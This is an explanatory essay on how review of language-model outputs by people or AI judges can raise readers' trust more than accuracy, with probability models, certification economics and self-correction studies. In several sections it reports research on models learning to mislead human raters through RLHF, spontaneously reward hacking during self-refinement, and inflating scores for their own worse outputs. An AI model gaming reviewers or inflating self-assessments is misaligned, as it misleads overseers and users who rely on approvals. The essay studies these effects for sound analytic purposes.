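# How review can make flawed AI outputs more persuasive without making them more correct

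## What a review stage is and how trust can rise without accuracy

A review stage is a step in which a person or a machine examines an output, and may change it, before it is used. Newspapers, law firms and hospitals had review stages long before computers. Many organisations now use them for the output of language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and can therefore write reports, answer questions and produce computer code. The reviewer is sometimes a person, sometimes a second language model, and often both in turn. Organisations usually add a review stage to remove errors. It can also make people more willing to rely on the output, and these two effects need not be the same size.

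Suppose a company wants to buy refrigeration units and asks a language model for a report on one supplier. The draft lists a safety certificate as current, but the certificate lapsed last year. A second model reviews the draft and suggests a clearer structure and more support in the section on compliance. The first model then moves the certificate into the opening summary, drops the word "apparently" and adds a link to the supplier's own brochure. A manager finds the new version well organised, notices that a second model has reviewed it, and approves it. The claim is still false, but it is now better presented and has passed review by both a second model and a manager.

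Commercial products follow a similar pattern. A post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, gauravanand's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026), describes a feature named Critique, in which one model plans the research, retrieves material and writes a draft, and a second model checks the sources, completeness and citations, then writes an improved version. According to Microsoft's help page for the feature, the aim is a report that is "more reliable and easier to trust". A company could achieve either of these aims without the other.

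### The parts of a review

The producer is the model or person that makes the output, and the reviewer is the model or person that critiques, revises or approves it. A language model that reviews by scoring or approving outputs is called an AI judge.

Critique, revision and approval are separate acts. Critiquing means naming faults, revising means changing the output, and approving means declaring it fit for use. In the supplier case, the second model critiques, the producer revises and the manager approves. In Microsoft's feature, the reviewer both critiques and revises.

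These acts are worth distinguishing because each can happen without the others. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), a study of groups of AI models that solve mathematics problems together, describes a setup where a reviewer can send a correct warning and the next version still goes forward unchanged. Approval can also come without any critique, and the signed form can look the same either way. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning responsibility in applications of language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and reasoning.

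A revision can repair a wrong answer by making it right, or damage a right answer by making it wrong. It can also add polish, meaning fluency, order and a confident tone, without changing whether the answer is correct. The revision of the supplier report added a good deal of polish but neither repaired nor damaged the claim about the certificate.

A reviewer who approves or rejects outputs can make two kinds of error, so measuring the reviewer's accuracy takes two numbers. The catch rate, also called recall or the correct rejection rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer must accept or reject every output, the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs accepted, equals one minus the catch rate.

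A low catch rate can have two quite different causes. The reviewer may be unable to tell right from wrong outputs, or may be able to tell them apart reasonably well and still wave most things through. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, separates the two. Discriminability is how well a reviewer separates right from wrong outputs. The decision criterion is how readily the reviewer accepts an output of either kind. The usual formulas are

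d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = ½ [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

where d′ is discriminability, c is the criterion, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A lower c means a greater readiness to accept. Take a reviewer who catches 80% of wrong outputs and wrongly rejects 20% of correct ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.68 and a c of zero. A second reviewer catches only 60% but wrongly rejects only 8%. Her d′ is about 1.66, almost the same, while her c is about −0.58. She is roughly as good a judge as the first reviewer, and she lets through twice as many of the wrong outputs.

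### How trust can get ahead

The accuracy gain of a review stage is how much it raises the share of correct outputs. The trust gain is how much it raises people's acceptance of the outputs or their confidence in them. The trust gain can exceed the accuracy gain in three ways, all of which occur in the supplier case.

Review can raise trust without improving accuracy by making the output look better. The second model asked for more support, and the producer found a brochure. A producer can meet such a request for a false claim about as easily as for a true one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that users may take polished style as a sign of reliability, since language models write invented content as fluently and confidently as facts. If they are right, each round of editing that adds polish may also make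 readers less likely to stop and check.

This can happen on a much larger scale during training. Developers commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, the developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and they then adjust the first model so that its outputs earn higher predicted ratings. Every rater is effectively a reviewer, and the training selects for approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that are easy to confuse: whether an output is correct, as experts without a time limit would judge it; whether individual people under time pressure rate it as correct; and the score the second model gives it. If raters tend to overlook subtle errors and favour assertive answers, the second model learns the same tendencies from their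 ratings. Training can then raise approval without improving correctness, even if no one intends it.

Trust can also rise because the reader learns that somebody checked the report. The purchasing committee may trust the report more just from hearing that a second model and a manager went over it, even if it reads the report the same way. Some of the added trust may be deserved, because an approved report is more likely to be right if the reviewer catches many errors and passes most correct work. A short formula gives the size of that increase from the catch rate and the false rejection rate, but the committee seldom knows either rate, so it has to guess how much the approval should raise its trust.

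Legitimation is the effect by which review makes an output or decision seem justified, whatever the review found. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that this happens in government. He surveyed 41 policy documents that prescribe or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that such rules give policymakers and the public a false sense of security when the overseers cannot in practice do what the rules expect. For example, the Austrian Public Employment Service uses an algorithm to inform decisions about what help job seekers get. The agency praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when critics raised concerns, it described the output as a mere "second opinion" that a human must review. On Green's account, the review requirement lets an agency take credit for the algorithm when things go well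 and blame the frontline worker when they do not. His argument concerns how institutions defend their choices. Experiments with readers are needed to test whether an individual believes a document more after hearing that someone reviewed it.

The remaining way trust can rise without accuracy is through the reviewer's own judgement. A claim usually comes with a supporting explanation and some indication of its source, and both can incline the reviewer to accept it before testing it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how explanations affect AI judges that can read images as well as text. The judge sees an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and has to decide whether the answer fits the image. The answer comes with a sensible-sounding rationale in some conditions and alone in others. The rationale doesn't change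 the image, so a judge that checks the answer properly has little reason to become more lenient toward a wrong one.

The source of a comment can matter in a similar way. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tests how AI judges respond when told that a senior expert has already looked at the work. The expert's remark in that experiment is unfavourable, and deference can lead judges to reject good work as well as accept bad work. Deference produces surplus trust only when the earlier opinion was favourable, as the second model's more or less was in the supplier case.

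The best-known form of this pull among people who review machine output is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and give too little weight to contrary information. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The manager could make both errors with one signature, accepting the certificate because it is in the report and failing to look it up because the second model didn't flag it.

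When trust rises without accuracy, the result can be overreliance, which means following wrong AI advice when one would have done better without it. Overreliance is a behaviour, so it differs from trust, which is an attitude. A manager with no time to do anything else may rely on a report he does not much trust.

### When a gain in trust is too large

Review often helps. A second reader may know something the producer did not, or may open a source the producer only cited. Anyone who had looked up the supplier's certificate in the issuer's register would have caught the error in a minute. In Microsoft's own evaluation of Critique, factual accuracy rose along with the quality of presentation. The question is therefore whether a review stage raises trust more than accuracy and, if so, which outputs receive the extra trust.

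An invented example with 100 reports shows why the second half of that question is needed.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 60 | 65 |
| Correct reports that readers accept | 50 | 60 |
| Wrong reports that readers accept | 10 | 20 |
| All accepted reports | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong reports as a share of those accepted | 17% | 25% |

The review repaired five more reports than it damaged, which raised accuracy by 5 percentage points. Acceptance rose by 20 points, and half of that increase came from wrong reports. If a reader acts on every report she accepts, one in four of those reports is now false, up from one in six before the review.

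A trust gain that exceeds the accuracy gain isn't always harmful, though. Suppose instead that readers had been too suspicious before the review and accepted only 30 reports, all of them correct, then accepted 60 after it, again all correct. Trust would have risen by 30 points and accuracy by the same 5, but nobody would have been misled. The review would have reduced underreliance, which is the rejection of correct advice.

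### What a study has to measure

A study has to measure both correctness and acceptance, with the review and without it. Researchers judge correctness against an answer they already know. Acceptance is how often people, or an AI judge, treat the output as right. The researchers then need to report acceptance separately for correct and wrong outputs, since a rise in the total could come from either.

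Known answers are the harder requirement to meet, so researchers tend to choose tasks with clear solutions. Wen and colleagues use multiple-choice questions about long passages, for which several people working without a time limit had settled the right answer, and programming problems that come with a reference solution and a set of tests. Documents such as supplier reports have no answer key, so results from quiz-like tasks may apply to them only in part, and it is hard to say in advance how much.

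Many evaluations take only one of the two measurements. Microsoft had an AI judge use task-specific rubrics to grade reports from its research agent with and without the reviewer, but the published results do not report whether readers accept more of what they read. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of a tool for writing literature reviews, asks participants to rate from 1 to 5 how far they trust the tool's summaries without further human checking. This rating measures their willingness to skip the check, but not whether the summaries deserved that trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the measures researchers use in this area and makes the broader point that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI advice in the right cases.

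The right comparison "without the review" depends on how the review might raise trust. To test whether an explanation sways a reviewer, researchers can hold the answer fixed and vary only the explanation, as Cai and colleagues do. Correctness then cannot change, so any rise in acceptance is a gain in trust without a gain in accuracy. Researchers can test the effect of news of a check in the same way, by showing two groups of readers an identical text and telling only one group that an expert has reviewed it. When the output itself changes, researchers have to establish the correctness of both versions.

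Changes in the outputs also make the comparison misleading. If a revision fixes the obvious errors, the remaining errors are subtle, and readers will miss a larger share of them even if the revision didn't make those errors more persuasive. When Wen and colleagues compare a model before and after RLHF, they address this problem by calculating the false acceptance rate only on questions that both versions got wrong.

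*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance strictly, counting a case only if the person first decided correctly, then received wrong advice, and then switched. To measure this, researchers have to record each person's decision before giving the advice. A study that shows participants the AI's answer from the start can count how many wrong answers they accepted, but it can't show which participants would have been right on their own.

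## Theory: what an approval tells the reader

How much an approval should raise the purchasing committee's trust in a supplier report depends on how often the reviewer approves correct reports and how often the reviewer approves wrong ones. If the committee misjudges how often wrong reports are approved, it can trust an approved report far too much or far too little.

### The value of one approval

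Let p be the share of outputs that are correct before review. Let a be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer approves, and b the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer approves. If the reviewer has to accept or reject everything, a is one minus the false rejection rate and b is the false acceptance rate. Of all outputs, a share pa is both correct and approved, and a share (1 − p)b is wrong and approved. An approved output must belong to one of these two groups, so

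P(correct given approved) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose 700 of 1,000 reports are correct, and a lenient reviewer approves 95% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones. He approves 665 correct reports and 240 wrong ones, so the probability that an approved report is correct is 665/905, or 0.735, compared with 0.70 before review. If a reader believes he approves only 20% of wrong reports, she expects 60 wrong approvals instead of 240 and calculates a probability of 665/725, or 0.917. Her confidence rises by almost 22 percentage points when the approval justifies a rise of only 3.5.

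The same rule is easier to extend in terms of odds, the ratio of correct to wrong. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) multiplies the odds before approval by a/b to get the odds after approval. The reports start at odds of 700 to 300, or 2.33. The lenient reviewer's approval multiplies those odds by 1.19, while the reader thinks it multiplies them by 4.75. The value of an approval depends almost entirely on b. Even if the lenient reviewer stopped rejecting correct reports, the probability that a report he approved was correct would be only 0.745.

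A reader can sometimes rule out the more optimistic figure without checking any reports. The lenient reviewer approves 905 reports in 1,000. If only 700 of the 1,000 are correct, at most 700 of the 905 approved reports can be correct, so the chance that an approved report is correct is at most 0.773. Anyone who knows the approval rate and roughly what share of the drafts are correct can estimate this upper limit.

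The formula uses averages, which can mislead about a particular claim. A reviewer may catch every arithmetic slip but never look up a certificate. His b could be quite low across all reports but close to 1 for lapsed certificates, and the second figure is the one that matters to the committee.

### A second reviewer

Organisations that doubt one reviewer often add another. The second approval multiplies the odds again, this time by the second reviewer's a/b, measured among the outputs the first reviewer approved. A second reviewer who copies the first approves all of those outputs, right or wrong, so her ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.735. A reader who assumes both reviewers are strict and independent multiplies the odds by 4.75 twice and believes the probability is 0.98.

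Two reviewers are independent in this sense only if, among wrong outputs, the second is equally likely to approve whether or not the first did, and likewise among correct ones. Two people who never speak to each other can fail this condition, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the wrong reports contain an obvious error that nobody misses, and half contain a subtle one that each reviewer misses 40% of the time, whether or not the other misses it. Each reviewer then approves 20% of wrong reports. If their approvals were independent, both would approve 4% of wrong reports. Instead both approve 8%, twice as many as a reader who assumes independence would expect.

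Shared evidence also limits what review can achieve. Aksu proves that no series of reviewers who all work from the same evidence can beat the best decision that evidence allows. Five models that read only the supplier report can't together discover what the issuer's register would reveal. For panels that vote, Aksu also gives an effective size, n / (1 + (n − 1)γ), where n is the number of members and γ is the correlation between any two members' errors. This size never exceeds 1/γ, however many members join. It measures how tightly the vote share clusters around its average, so it is a rough guide to how often the panel errs.

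AI reviewers share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that AI judges agreed more with one another than with the reference labels. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.33 in a panel of six. By Aksu's formula, six such reviewers are equivalent to a little more than two independent ones.

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that agreement among AI reviewers is not, on its own, evidence that they are right. They assume that the reviewers' verdicts depend on correctness only through a shared representation of the items, such as similar models would have. No statistic computed from the verdicts alone can then distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one, even with more reviewers, so someone has to compare the verdicts with the truth.

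### Resubmission until approval

A producer whose output fails review can often try again with the same reviewer or a different one, and the reader usually sees only the final approval. Suppose the reviewer is strict, with a = 0.95 and b = 0.20, and gives an independent verdict each time the unchanged output is submitted. As before, 70 per cent of outputs are correct.

| Tries allowed | Correct outputs that pass | Wrong outputs that pass | P(correct given approved) |
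|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 36% | 0.87 |
| 3 | almost 100% | 49% | 0.83 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 89% | 0.72 |

With enough tries, every output passes, and approval gives the reader no more confidence than the 0.70 at the start. This happens even though each verdict is as strict as the first, because the rejections are discarded.

How much of this happens in practice depends on how much luck there is in a verdict. Resubmitting an output won't help if the reviewer always returns the same verdict on it, but human reviewers are less consistent than that. *PaperScorer* (2026), a study of how predictable the acceptance of papers is, draws on an experiment at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which two committees judged the same papers. They disagreed on about 23% of papers, and the acceptance rate was about 26%, so each committee rejected roughly 44% of the papers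 that the other accepted.

The mix of obvious and subtle errors also changes the result for resubmission, but in the other direction. If half the wrong reports never pass and the other half pass 40% of the time, three tries let through 39% of wrong reports, compared with 49% if every wrong report had a 20% chance of passing each time. When reviewers make the same errors, a second opinion is less valuable, but resubmission also lets through fewer wrong reports.

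A different procedure, widely used in AI systems, is to produce a new output after each rejection. In the simplest case this does no harm, because the same a and b apply to every new output, and an approval on the tenth try is as good evidence as one on the first. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, explain why real tasks differ. They had language models write programs until one passed a limited set of tests, then checked the passes with a much fuller set. The share of passes that were false rose with the number of attempts. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the late passes came mostly from hard tasks, where correct programs were rare.

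The approval formula gives the size of such an effect. With the strict reviewer, an answer that passes has a 0.98 probability of being correct if the model gets the task right 90% of the time, but only 0.35 if it gets the task right 10% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to false passes. When that penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even when computing was free.

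### The break-even rule for revision

Approval leaves the output as it is, but revision can change p itself. Let R be the repair rate, the share of wrong answers that a revision makes right, and D the damage rate, the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − p)R − pD

Revision raises accuracy only if the repair rate R exceeds D × p/(1 − p), where D is the damage rate and p is the share of answers that are already correct. When p is 90%, the repair rate must be more than nine times the damage rate. A reviser that repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones falls short of this. Out of 100 such answers, it repairs 2 of the 10 wrong ones and spoils 2.7 of the 90 right ones, so accuracy falls to 89.3%. If the producer is right only half the time, the same reviser raises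 accuracy from 50% to 58.5%. A reviser that helped last year's weaker model may therefore harm this year's stronger one, even if the reviser hasn't changed.

Zhang also allows for damage that outweighs a repair, as it may when people have already acted on the original answer. If damage counts three times as much as a repair, one multiplies D by three. At p = 0.70, the same reviser raises accuracy by 3.9 points but is still not worth using under that weighting.

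The same rule applies over repeated rounds of review. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if R and D stay the same from round to round, accuracy converges to R/(R + D), whatever it was at the start. For the reviser with R = 20% and D = 3%, that is 87%, so repeated review would raise a producer's accuracy if it started at 60% but lower it if it started at 90%. The weakest assumption is that the rates stay constant. Constant rates fitted the five rounds that Yang and colleagues ran on several models, but a reviser that fixes the easy errors first would find fewer to fix later, and its repair rate would fall.

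A reviewer can repair an error only by having the right answer where the producer has a wrong one, so the overlap between their errors matters again. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) gives the gain in accuracy from review as α(e − π) − β(r − π). Here e and r are the error rates of the producer's and the reviewer's answers, and π is the share of cases where both are wrong. The team adopts the reviewer's answer with probability α where that would repair an error, and with probability β where it would introduce one. If the producer and reviewer each err in 10% of cases, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the team gains 5.4 percentage points when their errors are independent (both wrong in 1% of cases), but only 1.2 points when both are wrong in 8%. The reviewer's error rate is measured after reading the producer's draft, so a persuasive draft can shrink the gain by leading the reviewer into the same mistake.

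### A lower bar with the same ability

A reviewer can become more lenient without becoming a worse judge: the criterion c falls while discriminability d′ stays put.

If a reviewer catches 60% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones, the z-values of those rates are 0.25 and −1.28, so sensitivity (d′) is 1.53 and the criterion (c) is −0.51. Cai and colleagues measured a criterion shift of about 0.4 when AI judges saw a plausible explanation beside an answer. If the reviewer's criterion falls by 0.4, both z-values drop by the same amount, which lowers the catch rate to 44% and the false rejection rate to 5%.

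The shift barely changes the reviewer's accuracy. At p = 0.70 he gave the right verdict on 81% of outputs before the shift and gives it on 80% after, because the additional correct outputs he approves nearly make up for the additional wrong ones. Readers who rely on his approvals fare worse. Of every 1,000 outputs, he used to approve 120 wrong ones and now approves about 167, and the share of approved outputs that are correct drops from 84% to 80%. At p = 0.90 his accuracy would even rise, from 87% to 90%. Anyone who ranks reviewers by overall accuracy on mostly correct work will tend to prefer the lenient ones.

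If a reviewer's criterion shifts from strict to lenient while ability stays fixed, the catch rate and false rejection rate move together along a curve called the reviewer's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *ROC-N-Reroll* proves that the shape of this curve determines how accurate a system is on a given problem when it generates many answers and an imperfect checker selects among them. The formulas for d′ and c assume a particular shape, in which the reviewer's impressions of right and wrong outputs form two bell curves of equal width. When this assumption fails, a change in leniency alone can look like a change in ability, or the reverse.

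### Producers who aim at approval

In the examples so far, a and b stayed fixed, but they start to change once a producer stands to gain from approval. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target.

The approval formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a producer discovers that the strict reviewer likes a tidy summary and plenty of citations, and adds them to every output. Approval rises from 95% to 98% for correct outputs and from 20% to 50% for wrong ones. The wrong outputs gain more because nearly all the correct ones were already passing. The overall approval rate rises from 73% to 84%, which a manager may well see as progress, but the value of an approval falls from 0.92 to 0.82.

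This can happen without anyone intending it. In the programming experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, the models kept producing programs until one passed the tests. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Selecting outputs with a test lets through errors that the test doesn't detect. Training on reviewers' ratings, as in RLHF, may also teach the model to produce outputs with errors that reviewers miss more often.

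Aiming at approval can also do good. When getting things right is the easiest way to pass review, the producer's effort raises p. If p rises from 0.70 to 0.80 and the strict reviewer stays the same, the probability that an approved output is correct rises to 0.95. But something else that the reviewer rewards may be easier to supply than correctness. The producer of the supplier report, for example, found it easier to add a brochure than to check the register.

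Some rules still work when the producer adapts to them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person checks a claim step by step and rejects it at the first failure. Each passed check multiplies a running score by 1/q, where q is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes that check, including through human error. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ. The probability of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however cleverly the model chooses its answers. With q = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the person accepts after five passed checks. The hard part is establishing q, which has to hold for the answers a clever producer would pick, not just for typical ones.

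### What a certifier chooses to reveal

Economists have long studied the sale of approvals because buyers often rely on certificates for goods they can't inspect. Their models include the certifier's own interests.

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, considers an intermediary who can learn the quality of a seller's product and decides how much to tell buyers. In a class of such markets, a monopolist does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and can still capture much of the value of the trade. Roughly, buyers assume the worst about an uncertified product, so sellers will pay for even a bare pass. A bare pass also suits mediocre sellers, whom a detailed grade would expose, so the certifier can sell it to almost everyone. *Coarse Grades* notes that real pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which tests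 product safety, typically keep the exact results confidential.

Lizzeri also shows that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but this result depends on sellers knowing their own quality exactly and buyers being able to find out who applied. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) studies certifiers that conceal rejections, as scientific journals do. Authors commonly try a demanding journal first and move down the ranking after each refusal. Sellers want concealment because a known rejection carries a stigma. In this model, forcing certifiers to publish rejections leaves buyers less informed about quality. A plausible reason is that sellers who fear a public refusal would skip the demanding certifier and go straight to an easy one.

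Concealing verdicts does the most harm when the verdicts are noisy. Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* models rating agencies that each give an unbiased estimate of an asset's quality. The published ratings are still biased, because the issuer collects several and discloses only the best. If the issuer publishes the better of two such ratings, it overstates the asset's quality by, on average, a little over half a standard deviation of the rating error. Ratings of complex assets differ more, so the issuer gains more from shopping for them.

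*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) adds investors who take ratings at face value. With such investors, two agencies serve the market worse than one under a wide range of conditions, because the second gives issuers another chance at a good rating. Agencies also inflate ratings more in booms, when more investors are trusting and the agencies are less likely to be caught. Making issuers pay in advance, whatever the rating, removes the agencies' reason to inflate. To stop issuers from shopping for the best rating, agencies would also have to disclose every rating an issuer requested.

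Certification can improve a product as well as describe it. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let the seller choose quality and find that a certifier raises it, though not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) finds that a certifier who reveals nothing gives producers no reason to bribe her, but also no reason to invest in quality.

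An AI reviewer earns no fee, so the parallel with an organisation's internal review is loose. But the organisation picks the reviewer, sees the rejections and decides what to tell the reader. If it gains from speed, it has much the same reasons as an issuer to try again after a rejection and report only the approval.

### What a reader can find out

Checking a sample of approved outputs directly estimates P(correct given approved), but it doesn't show how much the review contributed. In an example by Chang and Zhang, three AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, whose decisions are treated as the truth. The experts accept 120, so the probability that an AI-approved paper is acceptable is 0.60. The experts don't read the other 800. If all 800 are unacceptable, the AI reviewers raised the share of acceptable papers from 12% in the full set to 60% in the set they approved. If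 all 800 are acceptable, they lowered it from 92% to 60%, which is worse than choosing papers at random.

Checking rejected items as well closes the gap. In the example, checking a random sample of 192 of the 800 is enough to estimate how many acceptable papers the reviewers missed, to within 5% of the whole collection, with 95% confidence. The sample doesn't need to grow when the venue adds reviewers.

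These models can't show what real readers believe. The reader who arrives at 0.917 is hypothetical, as are the investors who take ratings at face value. The calculation gives the size of her mistake if she makes it, but people who have signed off a few documents themselves may discount approvals heavily, and others may not think in rates at all. Even if we measure a reader's belief, different mistakes can lead to nearly the same number. Someone who thinks that 70% of reports are correct and that the reviewer passes 20% of wrong ones should end up at 0.92, and someone who thinks that 90% are correct and that the reviewer passes 80% of wrong ones should end up at 0.91. The first person overrates the lenient reviewer, while the second overrates the producer. An experimenter has to ask what each believed before hearing of the approval to tell them apart.

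## Experiments on AI systems that critique and revise answers

Since 2023, researchers have measured how often language models correct wrong answers and make right ones wrong when they revise. In the usual experiment, a model answers a question, and then the same model or another one critiques the answer. The first model receives the question, its own answer and the critique, and writes a new version. The critique and revision can be repeated for a set number of rounds or until the critique lists no more faults.

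The designs differ mainly in where the critique comes from. In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews its own answer without any new evidence, such as search results, test output or a hint about whether the answer was right. In other designs, a second model, a person or a checking program is involved in the review. Nearly all of these experiments measure accuracy against an answer key or quality as scored by a judge. They rarely measure whether readers trust the revised version more.

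### Early gains and what lay behind them

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write, critique and revise its own answers on seven tasks, for up to four rounds. Revision helped most on tasks judged by preference. GPT-4's preference score for conversational replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The critiques explain much of this difference, because ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good. Maths accuracy rose by more than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

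In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues showed that the gains reported in some earlier studies depended on using the answer key to decide when to stop, so that the model revised only wrong answers. With the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds of self-review. On multiple-choice questions about everyday reasoning, a single round cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to look for problems biases it towards picking another option, and that the wrong options in that test look fairly plausible.

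Huang and colleagues also found that the choice of comparison could make revision look more effective than it was. Madaan and colleagues had asked ChatGPT to write text that covered a long list of concepts, and revision raised its success rate from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement more clearly in the first instruction, first drafts succeeded 81.8% of the time, and revision lowered that to 75.1%. A review loop can also beat a single draft and still be a poor use of computing. When several copies of a model debated maths problems, using nine responses in all, they reached 83.0% accuracy, while a simple majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

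### Higher scores and smoother text

A model that can't tell whether its answer improved may still score it higher. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six models, mainly on translation into English from languages such as Yoruba and Igbo. After each round of revision, the new version replaced the old one only if the model scored it higher. Over ten rounds, GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations higher and higher scores, but a measure that compares translations with a human reference showed no matching improvement. An automatic measure of fluency did rise.

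One of the sentences was about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4's first draft described rats without diabetes that had developed it. Two revisions later, it read, "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The human evaluator scored both versions −11, but GPT-4 raised its own score from −11 to 0, which means a perfect translation. The models inflated their scores partly because they tend to favour text in their own style. The human check was small (one graduate student marked 50 translations per model, before and after ten rounds), but neither it nor the automatic measure showed a measurable improvement in quality.

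Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found a similar split in essay editing. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Researchers usually study it in training, but this experiment involved none. One copy of GPT-3.5 edited 23 college application essays over five rounds, and another copy criticised and scored them. Both copies and the human raters had the same written rubric, and three raters marked each essay. The AI judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round.

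In a control condition, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. The AI judge overrated the essays only after taking part in the editing. The gap between its scores and the human scores was clear when author and judge could see the same number of earlier rounds, but statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. Human scores kept rising along with the AI judge's only for grammar and punctuation. For ideas, detail and style, human scores levelled off after one round or fell. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and human ratings of its later drafts went up.

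More capable models still improve fluency more than accuracy, at least in literary translation. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, tested nine models, up to GPT-5.2, on seven language pairs. When people compared drafts with revisions, 98% of their preferences favoured the revision for fluency, but their preferences were much more mixed on how well it conveyed the original's meaning. An AI judge scored DeepSeek-V3's revisions 2.6 points higher than its drafts for fluency and 0.2 points lower for accuracy. When the same model revised without seeing the original text, it still gained 2.0 points in fluency but lost 3.8 in accuracy, so most of the fluency gain didn't depend on checking the translation against the original.

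Among experiments on revision loops, this result most resembles the supplier report, where the second version read better and was just as false. But the raters said which version they preferred on each quality, not which one they would rely on. Readers of a translated novel also care a lot about fluency, so polish is a more legitimate aim there than in a compliance report.

### What newer models have changed

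Models can now correct some of their own reasoning errors. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on satisfiability puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. Self-review removed about 66% of the errors on average and never changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 97% to 100%.

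The gains were smaller on harder reasoning tasks, where a model can't check its answers as mechanically. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of all answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Across the benchmark's task types, self-review tended to help more when answers were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). AI judges rated how verifiable each task was, so that figure is only a rough guide.

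Zhang measured how often revision repaired wrong answers and damaged right ones in 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. On the reading questions, instructions that pressed the model harder to switch answers added more damage than repair. Zhang also had a program decide, from the first answer alone, whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising everything cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But for a coding model on the cause-and-effect questions, selective revision eliminated a 28-point gain from revising everything. Zhang calls these results exploratory.

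Some of the improvement in such studies may come from tidier formatting rather than better reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) points out that a marking program sometimes can't find the answer in a response. If it misses more answers in first versions than in revised ones, the score can rise even when the reasoning hasn't improved. Zhang's most striking gain on GSM8K, from 17.4% to 43.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, starts from a suspiciously low score for grade-school maths, and I would want to see how much of it remains after correcting for missed answers.

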